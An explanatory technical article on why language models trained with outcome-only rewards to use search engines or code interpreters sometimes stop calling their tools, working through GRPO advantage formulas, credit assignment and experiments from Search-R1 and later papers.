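# Tool avoidance: models rewarded only for correct answers that stop using their tools

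## How a model is trained to use tools when only its answer is rewarded

Tool avoidance occurs when a language model that can call a search engine or a code interpreter stops calling it during training and answers from memory instead. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

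*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) combines two simpler questions into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Suppose a model with a search engine attempts this question twice. The first time, it searches for the first president, finds Sam Nujoma, searches for his successor and answers "Hifikepunye Pohamba". The second time, it gives the same answer without searching. It relies on parametric memory, the facts stored in its weights, because it learned this one in earlier training on large amounts of text. The scoring program gives both attempts a 1 because both answers match the reference answer. This is called an outcome-only reward because the program computes it from the final answer alone.

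### One attempt, step by step

A rollout is one complete attempt at a question. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the rollout procedure that most later work modifies. Its prompt tells the model to reason inside one pair of tags, to put a query inside a second pair if it finds that it lacks some knowledge, and to put its final answer inside a third. When the model closes a search tag, generation pauses while a separate program sends the query to the search engine and pastes the top three passages into the text, between tags that mark them as retrieved. The model can then reason about the passages, search again or answer. The rollout ends when the model closes an answer tag or has taken four actions. If the model stops without producing a query or an answer, the program inserts a line telling it to rethink, which also counts as an action.

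Jin and colleagues print one rollout in which the question is where the singer behind Curious, a women's fragrance, was born. The trained model searched for the fragrance and found Britney Spears, then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It already had all it needed, but it ran a third search, on McComb, before answering correctly. Jin and colleagues interpret the extra search as self-checking. A model trained similarly but without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

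The prompt doesn't require the model to search and lets it answer directly if it finds that it needs no further knowledge. Jin and colleagues deliberately left out any instruction that it must search, to see what the model would learn by itself. *R1-Searcher* (2025), a similar system with different tags, also permits a search "if necessary". *ToRL* (2025) trains models on mathematics problems with a code interpreter. Its loop is the same, except that the model writes a block of code and gets back whatever the code prints.

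The model writes only part of the text in such a rollout. The rest is passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and an algorithm that made them more or less probable would be training the model on words it never chose. Jin and colleagues therefore leave retrieved tokens out of the loss (the quantity that training minimises), which is called loss masking. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, averaged 43.1% correct answers across seven question sets when trained with masking and 34.3% without it. The three-billion-parameter version gained less, rising from 26.2% to 30.3%. The model still reads the masked passages before it writes its next token, and training can change whether it searches, how it words the query, and how it uses the result.

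### Scoring the answer

The usual reward is exact match (EM), which is 1 if the answer equals a reference answer after normalisation and 0 otherwise. Normalisation removes differences in things such as capitalisation, punctuation and articles. For the MuSiQue question "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", the answer "The pound sterling." scores 1 against the reference "pound sterling", while "sterling" alone scores 0.

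Token F1 gives partial credit. *StepSearch* (2025), which uses it as a reward, defines it as twice the number of words two answers share, divided by the total number of words in both. In *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark that graded systems on both exact match and F1, two people answered the same question with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Leaving out "the", the second answer has four words and shares two with the first, so F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 4), or about 0.67. Exact match is 0, even though the answers don't conflict. When human answers on SQuAD were compared with other humans' answers, they scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1.

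Search-R1 rewards only exact match. *ReSearch* (2025), another early system, rewards token F1 and correct formatting. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports a small comparison from R1-Searcher in which F1 worked better than exact match for a seven-billion-parameter model, though each measure was tested in only one training run. Under either measure, the Namibia answer gets full marks whether the model gives it from memory or after two searches.

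### From scores to updates

A score has to become an update to the model, and the algorithm decides how. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which samples several rollouts of the same question and compares them with one another. Each rollout gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the tokens of that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

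Of four rollouts of the Namibia question, two might search and answer "Hifikepunye Pohamba", a third might give the same name from memory, and the fourth might stop one step early and answer "Sam Nujoma". The rewards are then 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so the three correct rollouts each get an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433, about +0.58, and the wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433, about −1.73. The correct rollout without a search gets the same advantage as the two with searches. Every token the model wrote in a rollout is assigned that rollout's advantage, whether the token belongs to the reasoning, a query or the answer.

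Two details matter when reading results. Some programs compute the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the group size, which here would give 0.5 and advantages of +0.5 and −1.5; the signs stay the same, but as *OR Else* (2026) notes, the estimate does depend on the convention. And if all four rollouts score the same, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the scores on that question teach the model nothing. (A small constant in the denominator keeps the program from dividing by zero.)

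Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older alternative, trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward. It computes the advantage from how far a rollout's reward is above or below that prediction. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster, since PPO's value model takes time to become useful, but that GRPO's reward collapsed in long runs while PPO's stayed stable.

GRPO also keeps a safeguard from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Once an update has moved a token's probability outside a set band around its old value, the algorithm gives no credit for moving it further in that direction. In Search-R1, the band is 20% either way. Another term penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, with a weight of only 0.001.

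### The Search-R1 recipe

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters, and later fourteen billion, for 500 steps on questions from two public datasets. The search engine covered a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They used PPO by default and compared it with GRPO, which used five rollouts per question. They gave no extra reward for searching or for correct formatting.

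The seven-billion-parameter model reached an average exact match of 0.431 over the seven question sets. A model of the same size that was given retrieved passages with the question, but no reinforcement learning, reached 0.304. Reinforcement learning without a search engine reached 0.276. The model also searched more often per rollout as training went on. An outcome-only reward can therefore teach a model to search, and any explanation of tool avoidance has to be consistent with this result.

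Many later papers keep the recipe and change one part. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, reuse its prompt and two training sets to study what goes wrong in the searches. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) rebuilds the recipe with the published settings as a baseline for models that query a database of linked facts.

Researchers had practical reasons for rewarding only the answer. Earlier systems either followed hand-written workflows in the prompt or learned by imitating recorded examples of good searching, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Somebody has to produce those examples, and *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) identifies the cost of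 labelling intermediate steps by hand as the main obstacle to producing them at scale. An outcome-only reward needs just a question and its answer, and existing datasets hold hundreds of thousands of such pairs.

There is also a technical reason to use reinforcement learning, which needs only the final score. Ordinary training traces an error backwards through every calculation that led to it, and it cannot do that through a search engine. The model DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason at length from simple rule-based rewards, which made the approach look promising, and Search-R1 modelled its reward on that example. Search-R1 does not train a separate network to judge rollouts, because doing so would take more computation and because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the exact form of the reward.

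All this assumes that a model trained to get answers right will learn to search well in the process. Wang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and dispute it. How safe the assumption is depends a good deal on the questions.

### The question sets

Four datasets recur in this research. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) introduced NQ, a set of real Google queries whose answers annotators found in Wikipedia pages. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about single facts, many of them concerning obscure people and things, because NQ and similar sets lean heavily towards well-known subjects, which models remember best. GPT-3, a large model of that time, answered 35% of PopQA correctly from memory, but the strongest model in the GPT-3 family answered only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular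 subjects.

The other two sets contain multi-hop questions, which require several linked facts. HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote while looking at pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, give the example of asking when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, which requires first identifying him as Thom Yorke. By their count, though, about 18,000 of the training questions mostly need one paragraph. For MuSiQue, which is stricter, Trivedi and colleagues chained single-fact questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four steps. They kept a pair only if a strong model failed the second question after they removed the first one's answer from it.

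Jin and colleagues train Search-R1 on NQ and HotpotQA and test it on all four sets, plus TriviaQA (single-fact questions) and the multi-hop sets 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle. Their exact-match scores for Qwen2.5-7B show roughly how often the model can answer correctly from memory alone.

| Question set | Several linked facts? | Prompting only, no search | Reinforcement learning, no search | Search-R1 |
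|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | No | 0.134 | 0.297 | 0.480 |
| PopQA | No | 0.140 | 0.202 | 0.457 |
| HotpotQA | Mostly | 0.183 | 0.242 | 0.433 |
| MuSiQue | Yes | 0.031 | 0.083 | 0.196 |

The two columns without search measure closed-book accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly with no tool. On NQ, it more than doubles between the two columns. Part of the gain is probably due to answer format, since a wordy answer fails exact match and training teaches the model to give a short one. The first column also uses the chat-tuned version of the model, while the others use the raw one. Either way, the reward available from memory can grow during the same training that is supposed to teach searching.

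### What counts as tool avoidance

In tool avoidance, a model that can call a tool stops calling it but still gives well-formed answers. In training collapse, by contrast, the output breaks down and the reward falls. When *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* rebuilt the Search-R1 recipe on its database, none of the trained model's 3,531 outputs had a valid format. Such a basic failure is little evidence that the model preferred to answer from memory.

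Two measures of tool use are the tool-use rate, which is the share of rollouts that contain at least one tool call, and the call count, which is the average number of calls per rollout. If four rollouts make 0, 0, 1 and 3 calls, the tool-use rate is 50% and the call count is 1. Papers use other names for these measures. For example, *ToRL* reports a "code ratio", the share of responses that contain code, which is in effect a tool-use rate. A drop in the call count alone does not show that a model has stopped using its tools. If a model goes from three searches on every question to one, its call count falls but its tool-use rate stays the same.

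In some training runs, models stop using retrieval entirely. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) reports an unusually clear case in a system where one component does the searching. When only the final answer was rewarded, the tool-use rate on a fixed set of 1,000 questions fell from 99.5% at training step 300 to zero at step 400. Over the same hundred steps, the share of runs that produced a final answer rose from 49.9% to 99.3%. The logging program counted every query the model wrote, whether or not the search returned any passages, so a faulty search engine could not have caused the drop to zero.

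## When answering from memory earns more than searching

When a model is rewarded only for correct answers, training shifts it toward searching or answering from memory, whichever is correct more often. A model that searches badly can therefore stop searching, even though it would earn more reward if it learned to search well.

### The gradient on the decision to search

Take a single question and treat the choice between searching and answering directly as one decision. The model searches with probability s. If it searches, it reaches a correct answer with probability q_T (T for tool). If it doesn't, it does so with probability q_M (M for memory). A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so

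expected reward = s × q_T + (1 − s) × q_M

If s rises by a small amount, the expected reward changes by q_T − q_M times that amount. Training adjusts s only indirectly, however. The network computes a score for each option, and the difference between the two scores, z, sets the probability through s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A small increase in z raises s by s(1 − s) times as much. Multiplying the two effects gives

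gradient on z = s(1 − s)(q_T − q_M)

Reinforcement learning moves z along this gradient, which it estimates from sampled rollouts. The factor s(1 − s) is positive as long as both options have nonzero probability, so the gradient's direction depends only on whether q_T or q_M is larger. Its size also depends on s, because the factor is 0.25 when the model searches half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never searches.

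Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same expression for any two classes of answer. GRPO also divides the gap between the success rates by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the push but not its direction. To study graders that make mistakes, the researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the grader. As the formula predicts, accuracy on held-out problems rose when the grader passed correct programs more often than wrong ones, and fell when it passed wrong ones more often.

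Chen, Li and Zou (2025) report similar evidence for problem-solving strategies in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*. They sorted a model's solutions to arithmetic and mathematics problems into recurring strategies and measured how often each one succeeded. After reinforcement learning, the model used the more successful strategies more often, while the success rate of a given strategy often stayed about the same. If the success rate of searching were also fixed, a model would be right to stop searching whenever q_T was below q_M. But a model can learn to search better, so its present q_T may be a poor guide to how well searching could work after more training.

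The formula leaves out that a real model chooses again after each search whether to search or answer, and that one set of weights handles every question. An update therefore combines gradients from questions where searching earns more reward and questions where memory does. Success rates pooled over many questions can also mislead. A model that searches mostly on hard questions will fail more often when it searches, even if searching helps on every one of them. GRPO avoids this problem because it compares rollouts of the same question.

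### How clumsy searches lower q_T

Everything that happens after the decision to search counts towards q_T, including searches that never reach the search engine. If f is the share of searches that are well formed, g the success rate after a well-formed search, and b the success rate after a malformed one, then

q_T = f × g + (1 − f) × b

Suppose a model answers correctly half the time after a well-formed search, but 40% of its searches are malformed and all of those rollouts fail. Its accuracy when it searches is then q_T = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.30. If the model is right 35% of the time from memory, searching lowers its accuracy by 0.05. When the probability of searching, s, is 0.5, the gradient is 0.25 × (−0.05) = −0.0125, so training makes the model search less often.

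If the same model wrote every search correctly, q_T would be 0.50 and the gradient would be 0.25 × 0.15 = +0.0375, three times as strong and in the opposite direction. Searching and answering from memory break even when 30% of searches are malformed, so a model that starts at 40% has to fix a quarter of its malformed searches before training favours searching.

Setting b to zero is pessimistic because Search-R1 lets a model try again after a malformed call. But if 10% of rollouts with a malformed call ended in a correct answer, q_T would be 0.34, which is still too low.

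Wang and colleagues list "invalid searches" among the faults of models trained with outcome-only rewards. These include mismatched tags and queries made up of blank space or punctuation, and each one uses up a step without returning anything new. In their empirical study of search training, Jin and colleagues added a reward for using the tags correctly. This raised the average exact match of the base three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained with PPO, from 0.303 to 0.389. The chat-tuned version, which already follows instructions better, rose only from 0.325 to 0.334. The base model gained most on questions that need several linked facts, rising from 0.049 to 0.150 on MuSiQue but only from 0.406 to 0.428 on NQ. The reward covers all the tags in a rollout, so fewer malformed searches may not explain the whole gain.

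Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*. The raw seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could not reliably write its searches in JSON, a structured data format, and training failed completely. With Search-R1's simpler tags, the same model reached an average exact match of 45.5%.

A well-formed search can still fail because the engine returns poor passages or the model misreads good ones. Jin and colleagues print a rollout in which a model trained with a keyword-based search engine was asked which Hells Angel stabbed and beat someone at a 1969 rock concert. Its first search correctly identified the concert as Altamont, but the next two both returned a passage about fossil insects named after the Rolling Stones. The model then reasoned that the man was Ronnie Biggs and answered "Charlie Isham". The correct answer was Alan Passaro.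 Failures like this lower q_T, as do broken tags and training questions whose evidence is missing from the search engine's collection.

The success rate of answering from memory can also change during training. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the share of questions a model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so searching had to beat a higher success rate later in training. In the extreme case, Jin and colleagues trained a model on one question, and it did not learn to search at all. They attributed the high training reward in runs with very little data to overfitting. In the formula, a model that has memorised the only answer it needs has a q_M close to 1, so searching cannot improve on it.

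### The exploration trap

If the model from the worked example now searches on only 2% of its rollouts, a GRPO group of eight contains at least one search with probability 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15%. With the groups of five that Search-R1 used, the probability is about 10%.

In all the other groups, the model learns nothing about whether searching beats memory. GRPO's advantages within a group add up to zero, so if all eight rollouts made the same choice, their pushes on that choice cancel out. A group that does contain a search will favour searching only if the search ends in a correct answer. Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, give the probability that a group of N rollouts contains at least one successful use of the tool. In the notation used here it is

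1 − (1 − s × q_T)^N

If the model searches in 2% of rollouts (s = 0.02) and answers correctly in 30% of those (q_T = 0.30), the chance that at least one of eight rollouts searches and answers correctly is 4.7%. Raising q_T to 0.50 would increase that chance to only 7.7%.

The average update is also smaller. At s = 0.02, the factor s(1 − s) is about 0.02, roughly a thirteenth of its value at s = 0.5. A given change in z also moves s by only a thirteenth as much, so Rad and colleagues' equation for how fast the probability changes contains the factor squared. For the same gap in success rates, and ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation, s changes about 160 times more slowly at 0.02 than at 0.5. In their model, a probability of exactly zero can never recover, because there is nothing to reinforce.

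Meanwhile, the model gets almost no practice at searching. Training can improve the wording of queries only in rollouts that contain queries, so q_T tends to stay where it was. This is the exploration trap, in which the model has stopped searching because it searches badly and can't improve without searching more. To avoid it, q_T has to overtake q_M early in training, before searching becomes rare.

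*Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* reports how often models that read text and images used a Python interpreter, a web search or an image zoom. Kang and colleagues first trained the models on demonstrations, about a quarter of which used a tool. At the first step of reinforcement learning, the models used a tool in 27% of rollouts, and the rate then stayed between 20% and 35%. That is low, but it shows that models can keep using tools occasionally for a whole training run.

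On about 40% of the questions where the models tried a tool, every rollout that used one failed. Every rollout without a tool failed on about 25% of them. The first figure is higher partly because fewer rollouts used a tool, and a smaller set is more likely to fail as a whole. At a tool-use rate of 30%, a group of eight has two or three rollouts with a tool and five or six without. If every rollout had an even chance of success, two would both fail 25% of the time, while six would all fail less than 2% of the time. The difference therefore doesn't show that using a tool was the worse choice, though GRPO had no successful tool use to reinforce on about 40% of these questions.

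Kang and colleagues then tested whether the problem in training was a lack of successful examples. When all the tool-using rollouts for a question had failed, they kept the model's reasoning up to the point where it began a tool call and sampled new continuations from there, so that every new rollout used the tool. Adding 25% more rollouts this way gave results 1.1 percentage points better than adding 100% more ordinary rollouts.

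A model can also begin training in the trap. Jin and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's output. Early in training it rarely managed to start a search, which they attributed to weak instruction following, so it had few successful searches to learn from. With PPO it slowly learned to search and reached an average exact match of 0.344, against 0.434 for the ordinary Qwen model. The slow start is what the trap would produce. With GRPO it scored 0.100, but its training collapsed, so that result is little evidence about tool avoidance.

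*Internalizing the Future* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO, without any demonstrations beforehand, that late in training gave speculative answers in a single turn without using its search tool. The paper calls this a local optimum, meaning a state that no small change improves. The worked example is also a local optimum, because searching slightly more often lowers the reward, although searching often and well would raise it.

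### Training with four search engines

If the gap between q_T and q_M decides whether a model searches, then a worse search engine should matter only once it makes searching worse than memory. In a relevant experiment, Jin and colleagues followed the Search-R1 recipe with the raw seven-billion-parameter model and PPO, for up to 600 steps, and changed only the search engine.

One engine ignored the query and returned random passages. Another, BM25, matched keywords. The other two compared queries with passages using E5, a network that turns text into lists of numbers. One used a fast approximate comparison, and the other compared the query exactly with every passage. In the table, recall measures how well each engine retrieved the information needed to answer the questions.

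| Search engine during training | Average recall | Average exact match | What happened to searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.000 | 0.241 | The model soon stopped |
| BM25 | 0.176 | 0.352 | Calls gradually increased |
| E5, approximate | 0.261 | 0.379 | A moderate number of calls |
| E5, exact | 0.304 | 0.430 | A moderate number of calls |

The model stopped searching only when it was trained with the random engine. BM25 was much weaker than E5, yet the model trained with it searched more as training went on. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the model needing several refined queries to find what it was looking for. The result fits the formula. A model trained without a search engine averaged 0.276 in the Search-R1 experiments, so even with BM25, searching earned much more than answering from memory.

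With the random engine, the trained model still gave ordinary answers. When asked about the Hells Angel, it answered "Manson" from memory without searching, and placed the killing at Woodstock. When asked which celebrated American animator's style the French film *Delicatessen* follows, it said Tim Burton, but the reference answer was Terry Gilliam. Both answers are wrong but well formed, so this run is a case of tool avoidance.

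The model that gave up its bad search engine averaged 0.241, slightly below the 0.276 of the model that never had one, and it scored lower on each of the four question sets that recur in this research. The two models trained with different prompts, so the difference may mean little, but having had a bad tool and given it up brought no advantage. The model fell furthest behind one with a good engine, exact E5, on obscure facts. It scored 0.177 against 0.457 on PopQA, compared with 0.494 against 0.638 on TriviaQA.

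Average exact match is higher than recall in every row of the table. With the random engine, memory must account for the whole score. With the other engines, some correct answers in rollouts that searched probably also came from memory, although a model that rewrites its query can find more than the recall figure suggests. Either way, q_T measures how well the model does with the tool and its memory together.

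### Useless tools and harmful tools

Jin and colleagues say the model stopped using the random engine because the passages did not help it solve problems, but the formula predicts this only if searching made its answers worse. If searching is useless but harmless, the model answers from memory afterwards and does as well as it would have without the search. Then q_T equals q_M, the gradient is zero, and training does not discourage searching. Random passages could be useless or harmful, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

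A set of retrained Search-R1 models from May 2026 does separate them. The set covered Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters, raw and chat-tuned, trained with PPO or GRPO on NQ or HotpotQA. The main runs allowed four turns, enough for three searches and an answer. Some of the three-billion-parameter models trained entirely with a broken search engine, either a random one that returned three unrelated passages for every query or an empty one that returned none.

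The random engine reduced searching to zero within about 150 training steps in all three runs that used it. These runs started with raw models that made about 1.1 searches per question.

The empty engine had no such effect. Raw models trained on HotpotQA kept searching about once per question, much as they did with a working engine. A raw model trained on NQ with PPO went from about 1.1 searches per question to about 3.2. The chat-tuned version reached 4.5 (a model can search more than once per turn) before its training collapsed and the count dropped to zero. With GRPO, the chat-tuned model stayed near one search per question until its training also collapsed.

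There were only a few runs, all with a small model, and runs with a working search engine often broke down eventually as well. A count of zero searches therefore doesn't prove that a model learned to stop searching. The random-engine result is more convincing because Jin and colleagues also got it with a larger model whose answers remained well formed.

*TACO* (2026) values a tool call by comparing the model's answers before and after it, which helps explain why the two broken engines have different effects. The value is positive if the call turns a wrong answer into a right one, negative if it spoils a right answer, and zero if the outcome stays the same. By this measure, searching helps when it corrects more answers than it spoils. Random passages can correct an answer only by luck, but they can distract a model from an answer it knew. An empty result does neither, and an outcome-only reward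 doesn't penalize the wasted call.

*SOAR* (2026) reports a milder test of harmful search results. It replaced the correct evidence with misleading text in 5% of the training samples, all of them questions the model could answer from memory. Search-R1's rate of fabricated evidence rose by 2.15%, which *SOAR* attributes to the model learning to discount outside sources and rely too much on its own knowledge. This fits the direction the formula predicts, since searching could only hurt on these questions. But the test measured fabricated evidence, not the number of searches, so the support is indirect.

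A gradient of zero doesn't explain why searching increased with the empty engine. It means only that training doesn't systematically push z up or down. Gradient estimates from sampled rollouts are still noisy, so z can drift either way, and with few runs, drift may fully explain the increase. An empty result also gives the model another turn to reason, which might have improved its answers slightly.

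The clipping band in PPO and GRPO is another possible cause of the increase, which remains unexplained. The band's width is a percentage of a token's old probability, so a common token can gain more in absolute terms than a rare one. These models were already searching about once per question, and clipping might have favoured that habit. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews the evidence and finds that published results conflict on whether clipping has this effect when rewards are uninformative.

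### Whether models learn when a search is worthwhile

Lin and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a way for models to learn retrieval policies that respond to the task and to their own uncertainty, and that weigh the waste of needless queries against the risk of missing evidence. An outcome-only reward can teach at most half of this, because it penalises skipping a search when that leads to a wrong answer, but doesn't penalise a needless search unless the search itself makes the answer wrong.

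Tang and colleagues' results with a working search engine show that the same mechanism can also lead to too much searching. Searching did better than memory on average, and by step 50 of training with an outcome-only reward, almost every rollout included a search. A chat-tuned seven-billion-parameter model trained with the Search-R1 recipe searched on 83% of the questions it could have answered from memory. On such a question, q_T and q_M are both close to 1, so the gap is close to zero and the reward does not train the model to skip the search. The trap also works in reverse once s is near 1, because the model rarely tries answering from memory and so has few chances to find out that it could.

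Trained models still adjust how much they search to the question, to some extent. In the May 2026 runs, the seven-billion-parameter models searched more on questions with several linked facts than on single-fact ones. An outcome-only reward can teach this because extra searches raise the chance of a correct answer on questions with linked facts.

It seems to teach much less about noticing that a tool has failed. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave a trained Search-R1 model HotpotQA questions and a search tool they could break at will. When every search returned a paragraph from an unrelated question, the model answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and kept searching until its budget ran out on 45%.

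They also checked whether the model responded to the failures at all by comparing, at the same step of a rollout, a tool that had failed from the start with one that began failing only at the third result. A model that learns from bad results should be more likely to give up after the longer run of failures. This model was no more likely to do so, with a difference of −3 percentage points and an interval from −7 to +1. Stopping earlier would have helped a little, since the model's average success rose from 40.3% to 42.7% when Zhang and colleagues forced it to answer after five results in a row that it had itself judged useless.

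This is consistent with the random-engine experiments, in which models did stop searching. Searching led to worse answers in thousands of those models' rollouts, and training made them less likely to search in general. Zhang and colleagues' model would have had to infer from a few results in one rollout that its tool was broken. An outcome-only reward can make a model search less without the model learning to recognize a broken tool from its results.

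The obvious way to reduce needless searching is to subtract a penalty c from the reward for each search. For a model that searches at most once, the gradient becomes s(1 − s)(q_T − c − q_M), which is negative whenever searching raises the chance of a correct answer by less than c. The penalty therefore discourages useless searches, but also some useful ones. When Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty, searches fell sharply, accuracy was lower than with the outcome-only reward, and training collapsed at around step 250.

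## How the training algorithm penalises tool calls in failed attempts

Training can discourage tool calls even when the reward doesn't penalise them. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so when a rollout ends in a wrong answer, the algorithm makes every tool call in that rollout less likely, including the ones that worked.

### One advantage for a whole rollout

Suppose the failed rollout in the Namibia example searched for the first president, then stopped one step early. That search was the right first step, and the two successful rollouts that used search began the same way. GRPO still gives the query an advantage of −1.73 in the failed rollout and +0.58 in the other two.

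The algorithm often penalises tool calls that resemble those in successful attempts. *TAPO* (Dong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions about images with an image search, a text search and a zoom tool, and compared the calls in failed and successful attempts at the same question. At a moderate similarity threshold, more than half of the calls in failed attempts resembled calls in successful ones. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on NQ with the Search-R1 recipe. The paper counted the first search in a failed attempt as correct if it returned the same documents as a search in a successful attempt. By step 140, about 60% of failed attempts began with a correct search.

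*TACO* points out that when a rollout ends correctly, shared credit also gives a positive advantage to tool calls that contributed nothing.

These errors alone don't make training discourage good searches. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so a search that appears in every rollout is neither encouraged nor discouraged overall. If only some rollouts contain the search, it gets positive net credit when those rollouts did better than the group's average. Dong and colleagues call the negative credit a bias, but they calculate it only over failed rollouts. Over many rollouts, the credit from successes offsets it, leaving noise that matters most when useful calls are rare and each one appears in only a few rollouts.

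Their correction reduces the penalty on a call in a failed rollout if successful rollouts contain a similar one. The reduction is the similarity of the two calls, times the share of successful rollouts that contain such a call, times the average advantage of the matching calls, all scaled by an adjustable coefficient. In the Namibia group, two of the three successful rollouts contain the search. With a similarity of 0.9 and a coefficient of 1, the reduction is 0.9 × 0.67 × 0.58, or about 0.35, so the penalty shrinks from −1.73 to −1.38. The corrected advantage cannot rise above zero. Across seven sets of image questions, the correction raised the average accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter model from 62.5% to 65.2%.

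Kang and colleagues sampled new continuations from the point where a failed rollout began its tool call. If any continuation succeeds, they give the reasoning before the call a reward of 1 instead of the failed rollout's 0. They leave the rest of the failed rollout out of the update.

### When tool calls get negative credit overall

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) derives an exact condition under which the total credit on tool calls is negative, for models solving mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. A turn is the text the model writes before it gets a result back or finishes. The training algorithm is a multi-turn version of GRPO that counts a rollout's reward once per turn when it computes the mean and standard deviation.

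For example, a group might contain three correct rollouts and one wrong one. Each correct rollout has two turns and uses 40 tokens on tool calls, while the wrong one has four turns and uses 180. The algorithm counts each rollout's reward once per turn, which gives six rewards of 1 and four of 0, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. The advantage is (1 − 0.6) / 0.49 = +0.82 for each turn in a correct rollout and (0 − 0.6) / 0.49 = −1.22 for each turn in the wrong one.

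| | Three correct rollouts together | One wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 6 | 4 |
| Tool tokens | 120 | 180 |
| Tool tokens per turn | 20 | 45 |
| Advantage of each token | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| Total credit on tool tokens | +98 | −220 |

The sum is about −122, although three of the four rollouts were correct and all three used the tool.

To get the general rule, let M⁺ and M⁻ be the numbers of turns in the correct and wrong rollouts, and t⁺ and t⁻ their tool tokens per turn. With rewards of 1 and 0, the two advantages simplify to √(M⁻/M⁺) and −√(M⁺/M⁻). Multiplying each by the number of tool tokens it applies to and adding the results gives

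total tool credit = √(M⁺ × M⁻) × (t⁺ − t⁻)

In the example, this is √24 × (20 − 45), or −122. The square root is always positive, so the total is negative exactly when wrong rollouts contain more tool tokens per turn than correct ones. The share of correct rollouts affects the size of the total but not its sign.

The condition for a negative total changes slightly with the implementation. ToRL and Search-R1 count each rollout's reward once, however many turns it has. The advantages in the example are then +0.58 and −1.73, as in the Namibia group, and the total credit is about −242. Under this rule, the total is negative exactly when wrong rollouts contain more tool tokens per rollout than correct ones, which is easier to meet when failures run long. For example, a wrong rollout with four turns and 80 tool tokens has 20 tokens per turn, the same as the correct ones, so the total is zero in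 the multi-turn version but −69 in the per-rollout version.

The researchers measured the gap while training the chat-tuned three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 500 steps, with one batch of 128 rollouts per step. Wrong rollouts had more tool tokens per turn than correct ones in 468 of the 500 batches. The gap averaged 24 tokens per turn over the first 200 steps and 122 over the rest. Wrong rollouts also had more tool tokens per turn when the researchers trained on three other sets of mathematics problems, where accuracy ranged from 39% to 78%.

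### Longer rollouts and retries

Most current training programs average the update over all the tokens in a batch, which gives long rollouts more weight than short ones. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* compares this with giving every rollout the same weight. Suppose that each correct rollout in the example is 200 tokens long and the wrong one is 1,200. Tool calls make up 20% of each correct rollout and 15% of the wrong one. With equal weights, the average tool credit is

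(3 × 0.20 × 0.82 − 0.15 × 1.22) / 4 ≈ +0.08

When every token counts equally, it is −122 / 1,800, or about −0.07. The rollouts and advantages are the same, so the change in sign comes only from the weighting.

The researchers calculated tool credit for each of their 500 batches, once with equal weights and once with length weighting. The credit was negative in 8.2% of batches with equal weights and in 80.8% with length weighting. Length weighting turned it from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches and from negative to positive in 1%. Length weighting therefore accounts for nearly all of the negative credit in this run, though the researchers describe it as amplifying that credit.

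Equal weights may not be the right standard, because they divide a rollout's contribution to the update by its length. A token in a long failed rollout therefore gets a weaker penalty than one in a short failed rollout. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, removes this division to avoid the biases it causes. A comparison run with Dr. GRPO averaged 29.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, barely above multi-turn GRPO's 28.6%.

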